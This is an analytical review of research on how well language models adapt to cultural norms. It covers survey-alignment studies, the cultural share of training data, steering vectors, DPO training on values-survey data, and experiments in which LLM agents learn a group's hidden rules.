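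Much of the low alignment was due to noise in the models' answers. Consistency had a large effect on alignment (c was 0.62), and all the models were less consistent than the survey. Repeated samples of human respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. It is hard to attribute the low scores to unsettled norms, since the populations' opinions were steadier than the models' answers. But the surveys recorded people's own opinions, so they can't show whether the Danes have a norm about any of these topics.

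Newer models don't clearly do better on measures of this kind. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models with six countries on Hofstede's six numerical dimensions of national culture. GPT-5's total distance from the countries was 1,174, while the older GPT-4's was only 710. With country prompting, the distances fell to 1,006 and 668. Rystrøm and colleagues doubt that Hofstede's formulas, which researchers calibrated on people, mean the same thing for a language model, so the exact distances deserve little weight.

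### Where size helps

Larger models do better on many tests of cultural reasoning. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, found steady gains with size. But the gap between the countries or regions where models scored best and worst did not shrink, and at medium difficulty it widened. Letting models reason at length before answering brought only modest gains. This makes it less likely that extended reasoning, which the 90-society test did not use, would have changed that test's results much.

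Size also helps less in languages that a model handles poorly. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of culturally grounded analogies, Gemma 3's score in Arabic rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70% at 27 billion. In Amharic, models of every size scored between 24% and 41%, close to chance. The likely reason is that the models process Amharic poorly, which would limit their scores however settled Ethiopian customs are.

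In one comparison, a larger model did worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on detecting hateful and offensive posts in Arabic, and racist and threatening ones in Bengali. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the bad posts and rarely flags harmless ones. They also tested their own method, CultureManager, which searches the web for material about a culture, uses GPT-4o to turn the results into about 1,000 labelled examples in the task's format, and trains a small add-on for each culture.

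| Average F1 score | Arabic, 8B | Arabic, 70B | Bengali, 8B | Bengali, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 31 | 65 | 48 | 33 |
| After CultureManager | 57 | 68 | 52 | 51 |

The larger model was far better in Arabic but worse in Bengali. The Bengali drop is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models came from different Llama versions (3.1 and 3.3), and only 48 of the 999 Bengali posts in one task were racist and only 70 of 999 in the other were threatening. The larger model's score for threats also depended on the prompt, falling from 31 to 0 when the prompt described anthropological methods.

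The larger model's recovery after training is more informative because the labels stayed the same. The model matched them much better after seeing suitable examples, so its earlier low score was not due to a lack of norms to match. It is less clear why both sizes finished at about 51. The synthetic examples may have been too poor to improve either model further, or the people who labelled the posts may have disagreed about what counts as a threat.

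*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the broader question of whether models know which countries resemble one another. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion and currency. They used each model's probabilities for the possible answers to build a map of similarities between countries, then calculated how many distinct patterns each map contained and to what extent the countries shared them. For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries.

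*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that the Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the one with 70 billion, and that Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion versions scored about the same. All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country had its own and shared little with its neighbours. The human data used for comparison consist only of a ranking of nine items, and the study left out large commercial models. Still, neighbouring countries do share dishes and ingredients, so the models missed a real pattern, and the larger ones did not reliably do better. Larger models can therefore fail to improve even on a matter of fact.

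### The cultural share of the training data

If size alone doesn't help, the training data may lack what a model would need to learn. *The Culture Funnel*, by researchers at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, tries to measure this. The researchers collected 5.6 million items from ten public datasets and had a language model, Command A, tag each item's cultural content, subject and task, and the place it was about. The cultural tags covered facts about a culture, social dynamics, preferences and bias, plus a general category for things like foods, holidays and names.

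| Stage of training | Dataset | Items tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65% |
| Instructions to follow | Dolci Instruct | 1.5 million | 12% |
| Preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | 18% |
| Reasoning problems | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The last three stages belong to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The cultural share is much lower in these stages than in the earlier ones. By the researchers' own totals, it is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data, although they write the opposite. Within most subjects the preference data do have the lower share, but 42% of the instruction data are mathematics, which brings down their overall share.

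The choice of subjects also explains much of the drop in cultural content after pretraining, from 65% in the web text to 12% in the instruction data. If each subject in the instruction data had the same cultural share as in the web text, about 35% of the items would be cultural. The mix of subjects therefore accounts for 30 of the 53 percentage points, and lower cultural shares within subjects account for the other 23. Part of those 23 may be an artefact, because the researchers tagged whole documents in the web text but only users' prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request.

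The 65% figure should also be read with caution, because the researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so their sample is far less English than the web. Most of the cultural content consisted of facts and general references. That fits the pattern of shallow adaptation, since training data like this would contain many mentions of foods and holidays but far fewer discussions of what a guest owes a host.

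Three human annotators checked a subset of the items in each of several languages, and they did not agree well on the cultural tag. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on places was mostly much higher, such as 0.90 in English. There were seven cultural tags, so two annotators could agree that a text was cultural and still choose different tags. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but this disagreement is unlikely to explain the difference between 65% and 0.8%.

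As the researchers added languages to a dataset one at a time, the number of places kept growing, but its cultural share soon stopped rising. Coverage within a language was often lopsided. In the Portuguese web text, 74% of the cultural items with a known place were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. In Arabic, Egypt had the largest share at 19%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 11%, and Algeria was not among the top five. This may be one reason no model in the 90-society test recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when prompted in Arabic.

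The researchers then tried two ways of using the tags in training, both with small models of about 3.35 billion parameters. First they trained a finished model further on only the cultural part of the instruction data, about 475,000 items. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on NormAd, a test of adapting to the norms of different countries, and fell by 5 points in mathematics. In the second experiment they trained a base model on all the instruction data, with the tags attached to the prompts and answers. Compared with training on the same data without tags, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and by 6 on a test of social bias, but fell by 1 point on a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

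These results fit poorly with the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. The successful method added labels but no new texts about any culture, and the labels apparently helped the model learn or use what the data already contained. Extra training on cultural items alone did almost nothing. The labels did carry some information from the larger model that wrote them, and the results come from only one small model. Still, the model improved on norms without gaining factual knowledge, which suggests that supplying more facts is not the only remedy.

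Training can also damage cultural knowledge that a model already has. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, identified neurons that matter for cultural questions. Suppressing them cut scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but hardly affected scores on general language tests. Training models on general language tests could reduce their cultural understanding when it updated the parts that contained many of these neurons. Developers training a model for other skills might therefore weaken its cultural understanding without noticing.

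### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it and fail to use it. The best evidence for the second possibility comes from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but it correctly answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

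The researchers measured this gap with two-option questions about names, cities and customs. One answer was American and the other was from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. In the implicit version, the only clue to the country was the language of the question. The explicit version began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and models usually did better on it by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 to 22 points between two sizes of Gemma 2 and from 37 to 20 between two sizes of Llama 3.1. Adding even one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

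When the researchers had models write short stories, naming the country in the prompt made the stories more alike and, according to a language model acting as judge, more stereotyped. Readers from the five African communities had much the same complaint about stories that started from detailed profiles.

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a way to bring out the knowledge without naming a country. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts that mentioned a country and over matching prompts that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. While Gemma 2 9B was writing its answer, they added v to the numbers h in one layer:

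h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. The 2025 preprint reports the share of answers that fitted the country:

| Type of question | Language only | Steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 69–80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 72–74% | 91% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77–78% | 86% |

The ranges come from vectors that the researchers built from English prompts and from translated ones. A vector built only from questions about names also worked on the other types of question, so the model seems to have a fairly general internal switch for the local setting. When steered, the model wrote stories that were nearly as varied as those it wrote when given no country, and less stereotyped than those it wrote when given one.

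Most of this evidence concerns surface facts about a culture, such as names and cities, which a model can get right without knowing how people there judge a guest. CulturalBench, whose questions range from food to etiquette, comes closest to testing norms, and there steering closed only about a sixth to just under a third of the gap between the implicit and explicit prompts. The conclusion is firmer for factual knowledge, and *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reaches a similar one for mythology. It tested 18 open models on 270 entities from ten cultures and found that knowledge inside the models often did not appear in their answers.

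In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Arabic questions that called for advice or opinions and had native speakers from several Arab regions rate six models' answers for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and GPT-5 averaged 3.55. When raters gave these two models low scores, they often complained that the answer had a secular or Western framing, or that it presented both sides of a question they thought their community had settled. They rarely complained of factual errors.

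A one-sentence instruction to answer from Arab cultural norms raised Gemini 3.1's score to 4.57 and GPT-5's to 4.15. A program that the researchers had trained on the human ratings produced both scores, and it may partly reward the expected tone. Its scores for models it had not seen in training correlated with people's at 0.74. Even with these limits, the result counts against the idea that models can adapt only names and foods. Altinisik and colleagues also found that appropriateness fell for every base model when they replaced culturally aware instruction data with culturally neutral data, which supports the view that neglecting culture in post-training does real harm.

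Unused knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the failures in the 90-society test, because the models ranked the societies badly even though the prompts named the country.

### The level at which progress stops

If scores stay flat as models get larger, there are two possible explanations. Training may have included too little of the relevant knowledge, in which case larger models mostly get better at mathematics and code. Or the community may have no settled answer for any model to learn. The level at which scores flatten can help distinguish these explanations.

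Suppose the members of a community all agree on the verdict in 80 of 100 cases and split evenly on the other 20. A model gets a point each time its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen member. A perfect model would match in all 80 settled cases and, on average, in half of the others, so it would score about 90. If larger models level off at 90, disagreement explains all the remaining errors. If they level off at 60, disagreement explains only 10 of the 40 errors, and the other 30 must come from the models, their training or the test.

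Few studies of model size report how well a community's members agree with one another, so it is hard to interpret their finding that scores stay flat as models grow. Rystrøm and colleagues do provide a comparison. Their best model scored about 0.4, well below the correlation of 0.66 or more between samples of the same population. However, their models were tested on matching a spread of opinion rather than a single verdict.

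The Arabic ratings show the clearest sign of a ceiling for verdicts. On the most contested questions, some raters scored an answer 1 and others scored the same answer 5, and both sides gave coherent reasons. No single answer would satisfy both groups, however large the model. The researchers chose topics on which Arab and Western views differ sharply. They did not look for topics that divide Arabs, so such questions may be more common in ordinary use than in their test.

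Keeping a model's size fixed and changing its training is a more direct way to separate the two explanations. If the model then does better on cases it has not seen, there must have been something to learn. The gain on NormAd from tagged data and the larger Llama's recovery in Bengali both pass this test. But both results come from questions for which researchers already had an answer key, so they can't show how many of the questions people actually ask have an answer the community would recognise.

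## Training a model on one country's survey answers

If post-training data contain little about culture, one remedy is to add some, though more text in the local language doesn't seem to be enough. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models fitted Indian values no better. An average American respondent matched Indian values more closely than any of them. Some of the same researchers then tried a more direct remedy, training models on what people in a country think is right. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes their dataset and the resulting models.

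### From survey answers to training data

The data came from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept only the groups about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. For example, they kept the view that children should be obedient, but dropped belief in God and the belief that an election was rigged. Two of the researchers labelled the groups separately and agreed on about 80% of them. After discussing the rest, they kept 41 groups.

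The filter removes facts and habits but leaves only personal opinion. In the earlier example of the uncle in debt, a model trained on the adults' private views would learn to tell him he may refuse to pay, although the norm requires him to pay.

The released dataset covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, whom the researchers chose to match their country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model used the person's profile and answers to write five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would prefer and one they would reject. A model then expanded both replies into full answers like those an assistant gives. In one example, a Brazilian woman in her fifties asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety at her factory. The preferred reply advises her to stay out of the strike and report the danger through official channels,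 and the rejected one encourages her to join.

The researchers report about 500,000 such comparisons, all in English. They checked 50 by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers, though there were mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They then trained five separate copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, on roughly 18,000 comparisons per country. The method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For each comparison it tries to minimise

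loss = −log σ(β[log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and q₁ and q₂ are the original model's probabilities for the same replies. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in this study, controls how close the model stays to the original, with a smaller β letting it move further away.

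### What the training achieved

To test whether the models had learned anything beyond the survey's topics, the researchers scored them against a separate set of country profiles from GLOBE. This research programme rates societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as performance orientation (how much a society rewards good performance) and power distance (how far it accepts hierarchy). *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides 900 dilemmas for scoring language models on the same dimensions. One is whether a manager should award bonuses on merit or equally. Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, rated each answer from 1 to 7. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the country's across the nine dimensions.

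Training reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Country prompting reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The researchers also tried putting the country's nine GLOBE scores into the prompt, but the model often did no better than without them. A lack of settled norms can't explain that failure, because the target was nine fixed numbers that the model could read. However, the researchers only told the model that it could use the scores, so a firmer instruction might have worked better.

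Both the source and the amount of data made a difference. For India, the researchers compared their comparisons with others that they had generated in the same way from PersonaHub, a collection of invented people:

| Training data for India | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.304 | – |
| About 5,000 comparisons from invented people | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| About 5,000 comparisons from survey respondents | 1.069 | 18.1% |
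| All comparisons from survey respondents | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The limitation view predicts this pattern, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model. When the researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models for Brazil, the error fell by only 6.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model. They had not adjusted the training settings for these models, which may partly explain the smaller gains.

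Averaged over the five countries, the trained models improved on seven of the nine dimensions. They became worse on humane orientation and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries' answers on gender egalitarianism conflicts with the model's earlier safety training, since it would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If so, settled norms would not remove the obstacle on that dimension, because it comes from another of the developers' aims.

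People noticed the difference too. Of 176 evaluators, 104 compared replies from the survey-trained and original models and chose the one more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the survey-trained model was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where it was not significantly better than chance. The other 72 evaluators, in India and Brazil, compared the survey-trained models with one trained on Community Alignment, a larger set of preferences collected directly from people. They chose the survey-trained models with an overall probability of 0.57, and only the Indian result (0.62) was significant.

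These probabilities likely overstate the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. Some evaluators may also have rewarded shallow adaptation. One called a reply about family reunions "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested setting up a WhatsApp group, while the other model had suggested a recurring date.

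### Five models that resemble one another

The training made each model more like its country, but the five models remained very similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of countries across the nine dimensions, and between every pair of trained models. The countries were 0.494 points apart on average, while the models were 0.089 points apart, or about 18% as far.

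The trained Indian model improved but was still 0.943 points from India's profile, nearly twice the average distance between two of the countries. A model that exactly reproduced the profile of one of the other four countries would probably have come closer to India. Some of the 0.943 may be due to measurement, since the country scores come from questionnaires and the models' scores come from another model's ratings of their advice.

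Much of the improvement was probably the same for all five countries. If another country's model differed from the Indian one by 0.089 points, its error for India was at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, compared with 1.304 for the original model. Training on that country's answers would have produced at least three quarters of India's improvement. This is a rough estimate, because 0.089 is an average over ten pairs and the Indian model may have been further from the others. A direct test would score each model against the other four countries' profiles.

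A shared improvement could plausibly come from a general shift in the model's answers. Karinshak and colleagues found that four American models averaged about 4.5 on performance orientation when they answered the dilemmas, while the human baselines were 6.14 for the United States and 5.67 for China. A model that simply favored rewarding performance more strongly would move closer to both countries without learning how they differ. The evaluators' preferences don't rule this out either, because they compared the trained model only with the original or the Community Alignment model. Indians might have liked the Japanese model just as much.

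The lost variation could have been missing from the data already, if the language models that wrote the comparisons had made all countries sound alike. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained models on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the preferred replies and ignores the rejected ones. These models kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the data can't have been what limited DPO to 18%. The researchers also cite earlier work in which preference training made models' responses less varied.

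DPO could make countries more alike because of its loss function. Suppose 60% of respondents in one country and 80% in another prefer merit bonuses, and the original model recommends them half the time. If a share p of the comparisons favour merit bonuses, fully minimising the loss multiplies the odds of recommending them by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, for the first country and 4¹⁰, or about a million, for the second. The first country's model would then recommend merit bonuses 98% of the time and the second's practically always, so a difference of 20 percentage points would shrink to about 2. Supervised fine-tuning would ideally reproduce the 60% and the 80%.

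Real training stops well short of this ideal. The same formula would also exaggerate the difference between two countries whose majorities disagree, so it can't be the whole explanation. Some of the compression may also come from the test, in which each model gave only its most probable answer to each dilemma. A model that favours merit bonuses with 60% probability and one that favours them with 80% would give the same answer, whichever method trained them.

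Even the better method lost 70% of the variation, so the data may still explain part of the loss. The survey and GLOBE cover different topics, and the comparisons may contain less about what GLOBE measures. A wider spread is also not necessarily more accurate, as the test in 90 societies showed. None of this gives the obstacle view much support, though, because the target was again an average.

### Telling countries apart

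Agarwal and colleagues have another reason to think the data contain real differences between countries. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of the five countries a respondent came from, using only their answers to the 41 groups of questions. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they replaced the survey answers with a numerical summary of the synthetic replies, it was still right 78.0% of the time. The conversion into dilemmas therefore kept most of the information that distinguishes the countries.

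The fact that a country's members are easy to recognise doesn't show that they share norms. Suppose two groups' averages differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on each of 100 independent questions, with normally distributed answers. On any one question, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group only 56% of the time, so a single answer is almost no help in telling which group someone belongs to.

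If we add up each person's 100 answers, counting one standard deviation as one point, the groups' average totals differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20 points. The totals within each group have a standard deviation of only 10, because the variances add up to 100 and the square root of 100 is 10. The averages are therefore two standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them is one standard deviation from each, and 84% of people fall on the correct side of it. The classifier does well by combining many small differences, none of which has to reflect a rule that the group's members share.

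Real differences between countries are larger than in this example, though still modest on any single question. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) analysed the World Values Survey and found that country accounted for less than 10% of the variance in answers about desirable qualities in children and about 26% for religion. Even in the domains where countries differed most, answers varied more within countries than between them. If country accounts for 10% of the variance, two countries typically differ by about 0.47 standard deviations, and a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the lower-scoring one 63% of the time. If country accounts for 26%, this happens 72% of the time.

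Low classifier accuracy doesn't show that norms are absent, either. If everyone in two countries condemns theft, both have a norm against it, but a question about theft can't help a classifier tell the countries apart. High accuracy shows that groups differ, but identifying a norm requires testing whether people within a group agree.

### An average as the target

The country profiles that the models had to match are averages of answers from more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures, according to GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that these managers were not typical citizens. The training data, by contrast, came from representative samples, so a model could have learned the general population's values correctly and still failed to match the managers'.

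GLOBE also has two scores for each dimension, one for how managers say their society is and one for how they think it should be, and the two can be far apart. The American baseline for performance orientation in *LLM-GLOBE* is 6.14, but the American "as is" score in *Appendix 6 GLOBE Practices* is 4.49. The benchmark therefore seems to use the "should be" scores. Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which set they used.

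The choice matters because societies that score higher on a practice tend to score lower on wanting it. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010), in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, report this negative correlation on seven of the nine dimensions. One proposed explanation is that people want more of what they lack, but Taras and colleagues consider the matter unresolved. Whatever the cause, a model could move closer to what a country's managers want while moving further from what they say happens there. Someone who asks how to behave in an office there may care more about what happens than about what managers want.

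The evaluators answered yet another question when they judged which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The researchers told them that these values might differ from their own. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that individual expression mattered more to them. The researchers also asked which reply fitted the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent a population.

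Asking people about typical values comes closer to Bicchieri's account of norms than asking for their own opinions, because it concerns beliefs about others. But it leaves out what others would demand. One dilemma was whether to apply for a senior job in competition with several colleagues. A reply can be typical of Japanese values without showing whether the colleagues would hold the application against the applicant.

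In *On “Nationology”* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues give the best defence of using national averages. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so variation between individuals is no objection to averaging. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its members' values towards a common centre, which averaging reveals by removing random individual variation. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added very little.

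Part of this result comes from averaging. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in individual answers, and each town is a random sample of 100 people from its country. Averaging the answers within each town divides the other 90% by 100, to 0.9%. Country then accounts for 10 parts in 10.9, or 92%, of the variance between town averages, even though people in the same town disagree as much as before.

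The rest of the result is informative, because towns need not resemble random samples. If each town had its own values, averaging within towns would preserve those differences and nations would explain much less. Akaliyski and colleagues therefore have good evidence that national averages describe something real. Their finding also counts against the hope of finding settled norms by looking at towns instead of nations, at least for the broad values that such surveys measure. But Taras and colleagues point out that most countries contain people at both ends of any cultural dimension. For a user who wants one verdict, that disagreement is part of the answer, and a model trained to match the centre may give the majority's advice without mentioning that many people in the country would advise the opposite.

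## Norms invented for an experiment

When a model gets a survey answer wrong, the reason could always be that the country has no real norm on the matter. Researchers can rule this out by inventing a norm and making every member of a group follow it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading the Room*, where a newcomer had to work out the rule that a small group of language models followed.

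The experiment tests normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, connect them to the behaviour that caused them, and act differently afterwards. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use the term in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The concept draws on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast that a group keeps order by sharing one classification of acts as punishable or not.

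### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary rules about how to write a message. Ten involved made-up words, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The others were ordinary requirements, such as including a dagger symbol, beginning with a greeting or using fewer than 30 words. A model may have been trained on many greetings, but it can't predict that this group requires them.

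Each group had two established members, both GPT-5 nano, and one newcomer, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They debated 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge. Each debate went as follows:

1. All three models write an answer with their reasoning. The members know the rule and follow it.
2. In each of the next rounds, the newcomer either watches the members or sends them its own message.
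3. If its message follows the rule, the members share their answers and reasoning. If not, they reply only "No response."
4. The newcomer revises its answer.

At first the newcomer mostly watches, and by the last question it always takes part. It has reason to learn the rule, because its accuracy improves when it can read the members' reasoning. But the only sanction is "No response.", which doesn't indicate what was wrong with the message.

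### Knowing that there is a rule

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. But Sonnet could probably answer most of the questions better than two GPT-5 nanos, so exclusion may have been only a small disadvantage.

The instructions also made the task harder by never mentioning a rule. They told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. If the members are waiting for a dagger, a model might follow this advice by becoming friendlier, which would not help.

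Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that uses its own language model to rewrite the newcomer's message before the members see it. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, had earlier built a component of this kind to help agents work out which of several rule-giving bodies a group obeyed. The new experiment compared four designs:

- **Direct Edit** shows the model past conversations and asks it to make the message fit their patterns. Messages followed the rule 61% of the time on average.
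- **Infer + Edit** asks the model to describe the rule and then apply it. The rate was 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.
- **Contrastive** compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they ignored.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each member seems to believe the rule is.

If the published averages weight all four designs equally, the last two together averaged about 48%. The language model mattered at least as much as the design. Across the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 68.5% of the time, compared with about 35% for the two smaller models.

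Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a dedicated component to learn a norm. But the modules changed the instructions as well as the architecture. Three of the four revealed that the group had a hidden rule, and the Theory of Mind prompt also revealed that the rule concerned surface conventions such as symbols and formatting. Some of the gain could have come from these hints.

Some models follow a group's unstated norm much more often when told that one might exist. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) had models write the next message in 38 invented group chats, whose members shared an unstated habit such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. This hint, which did not identify the habit, raised Claude Fable 5's success rate from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed, and Mistral Medium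 3.1's fell by 10.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, which may have inflated its own score.

Some strong models can learn a group's habit from a transcript without any added component if they know to look for a habit. A user who asks what a guest owes a host in Kano gives the model that hint, so the results with modules are more relevant to cultural adaptation than the failure of the newcomer with only a memory.

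### Easy rules and hard rules

Success varied widely with the type of rule. These are averages over modules and models:

| Type of rule | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a tick | 61% |
| Put a made-up word in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word a minimum number of times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
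| Replace a word throughout | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use an exact count | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

These rates depend on both learning a rule and carrying it out. A model could learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount.

Some of the prompts also conflicted with the rules. The Contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text with no special characters, although about a third of the rules required a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind prompts instructed the model to ignore length, which Wynn and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when the rule is about length.

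Other failures are harder to attribute to the norms themselves. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The members were equally strict about both words, so the difference must come from the model or from what it happened to see during the debates.

### Copying habits along with the rule

In a real group, members have personal habits as well as shared norms, and a newcomer has to tell the two apart. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might require a smiley face while one member also wrote everything in lower case.

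The modules that followed the rule best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. In one group that required a lightning emoji, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the emoji but also treated a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as compulsory. In another, the Contrastive module missed the required star and mistook saying "velmish" for the rule.

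Direct Edit's instructions were to match the patterns in the conversations, so matching all of them was hardly a failure. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind results are stronger evidence, because those modules were supposed to find what separated accepted messages from rejected ones. They copied fewer habits than Direct Edit, but still many. A few cases may be accidental, since a word like "side" also appears in ordinary answers.

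Copying a harmless habit can also be sensible. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that a habit is part of the rule, and it would lose 10 points if excluded. Leaving the habit out has an expected loss of 2 points, so copying it is worthwhile whenever doing so loses fewer than 2 points.

To make copying members' habits use up much of a message, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B.

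The models that had copied most before had the largest drops, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The new habits were also longer and more noticeable than the old ones, which may have made the rule harder to spot. Using the same long habits with and without the word limit would separate the two effects.

### The comparison with children

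Psychologists call the copying of useless actions over-imitation. In a typical experiment, a child watches someone perform a useless step and then a useful one to get a reward, and copies both. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that children frequently criticise a puppet that leaves out the useless step. This suggests that they see the step as part of how the task should be done, not merely as a way to get the reward.

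Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that children copy selectively, imitating fewer useless actions when they lose something by doing so. They argue that language models lack this selectivity, and so only imitate the norms they appear to learn.

People aren't always selective, though. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, over-imitation (copying useless actions) increases with age, and adults do it more faithfully than preschool children. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and cites earlier work in which over-imitation was very hard to suppress. No people took part in the debate experiment, so it can't show how many would have copied "velmish" to be safe.

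### Stronger models and clearer sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two authors with *Reading the Room*, tested stronger models. It put a newcomer in a simulated public place, such as a café, where the other characters followed one of 50 arbitrary rules, like leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer had 200 turns to run its own errands and learn the rule, and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. The newcomer then had to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

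Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four smaller models scored between 0 and 3.3%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%. So about 47 of the 56 points it originally missed were due to not having learned the rule, and about 9 to failing to apply it.

Across 25 of the rules, the best score among the roughly four people who tried each rule averaged 88%. This shows that people can learn the rules, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

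The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs about the rule improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and dropped the belief only when it was punished itself. Its memory held only the last ten turns and a few earlier violations, so it never had access to all 173 moves at once.

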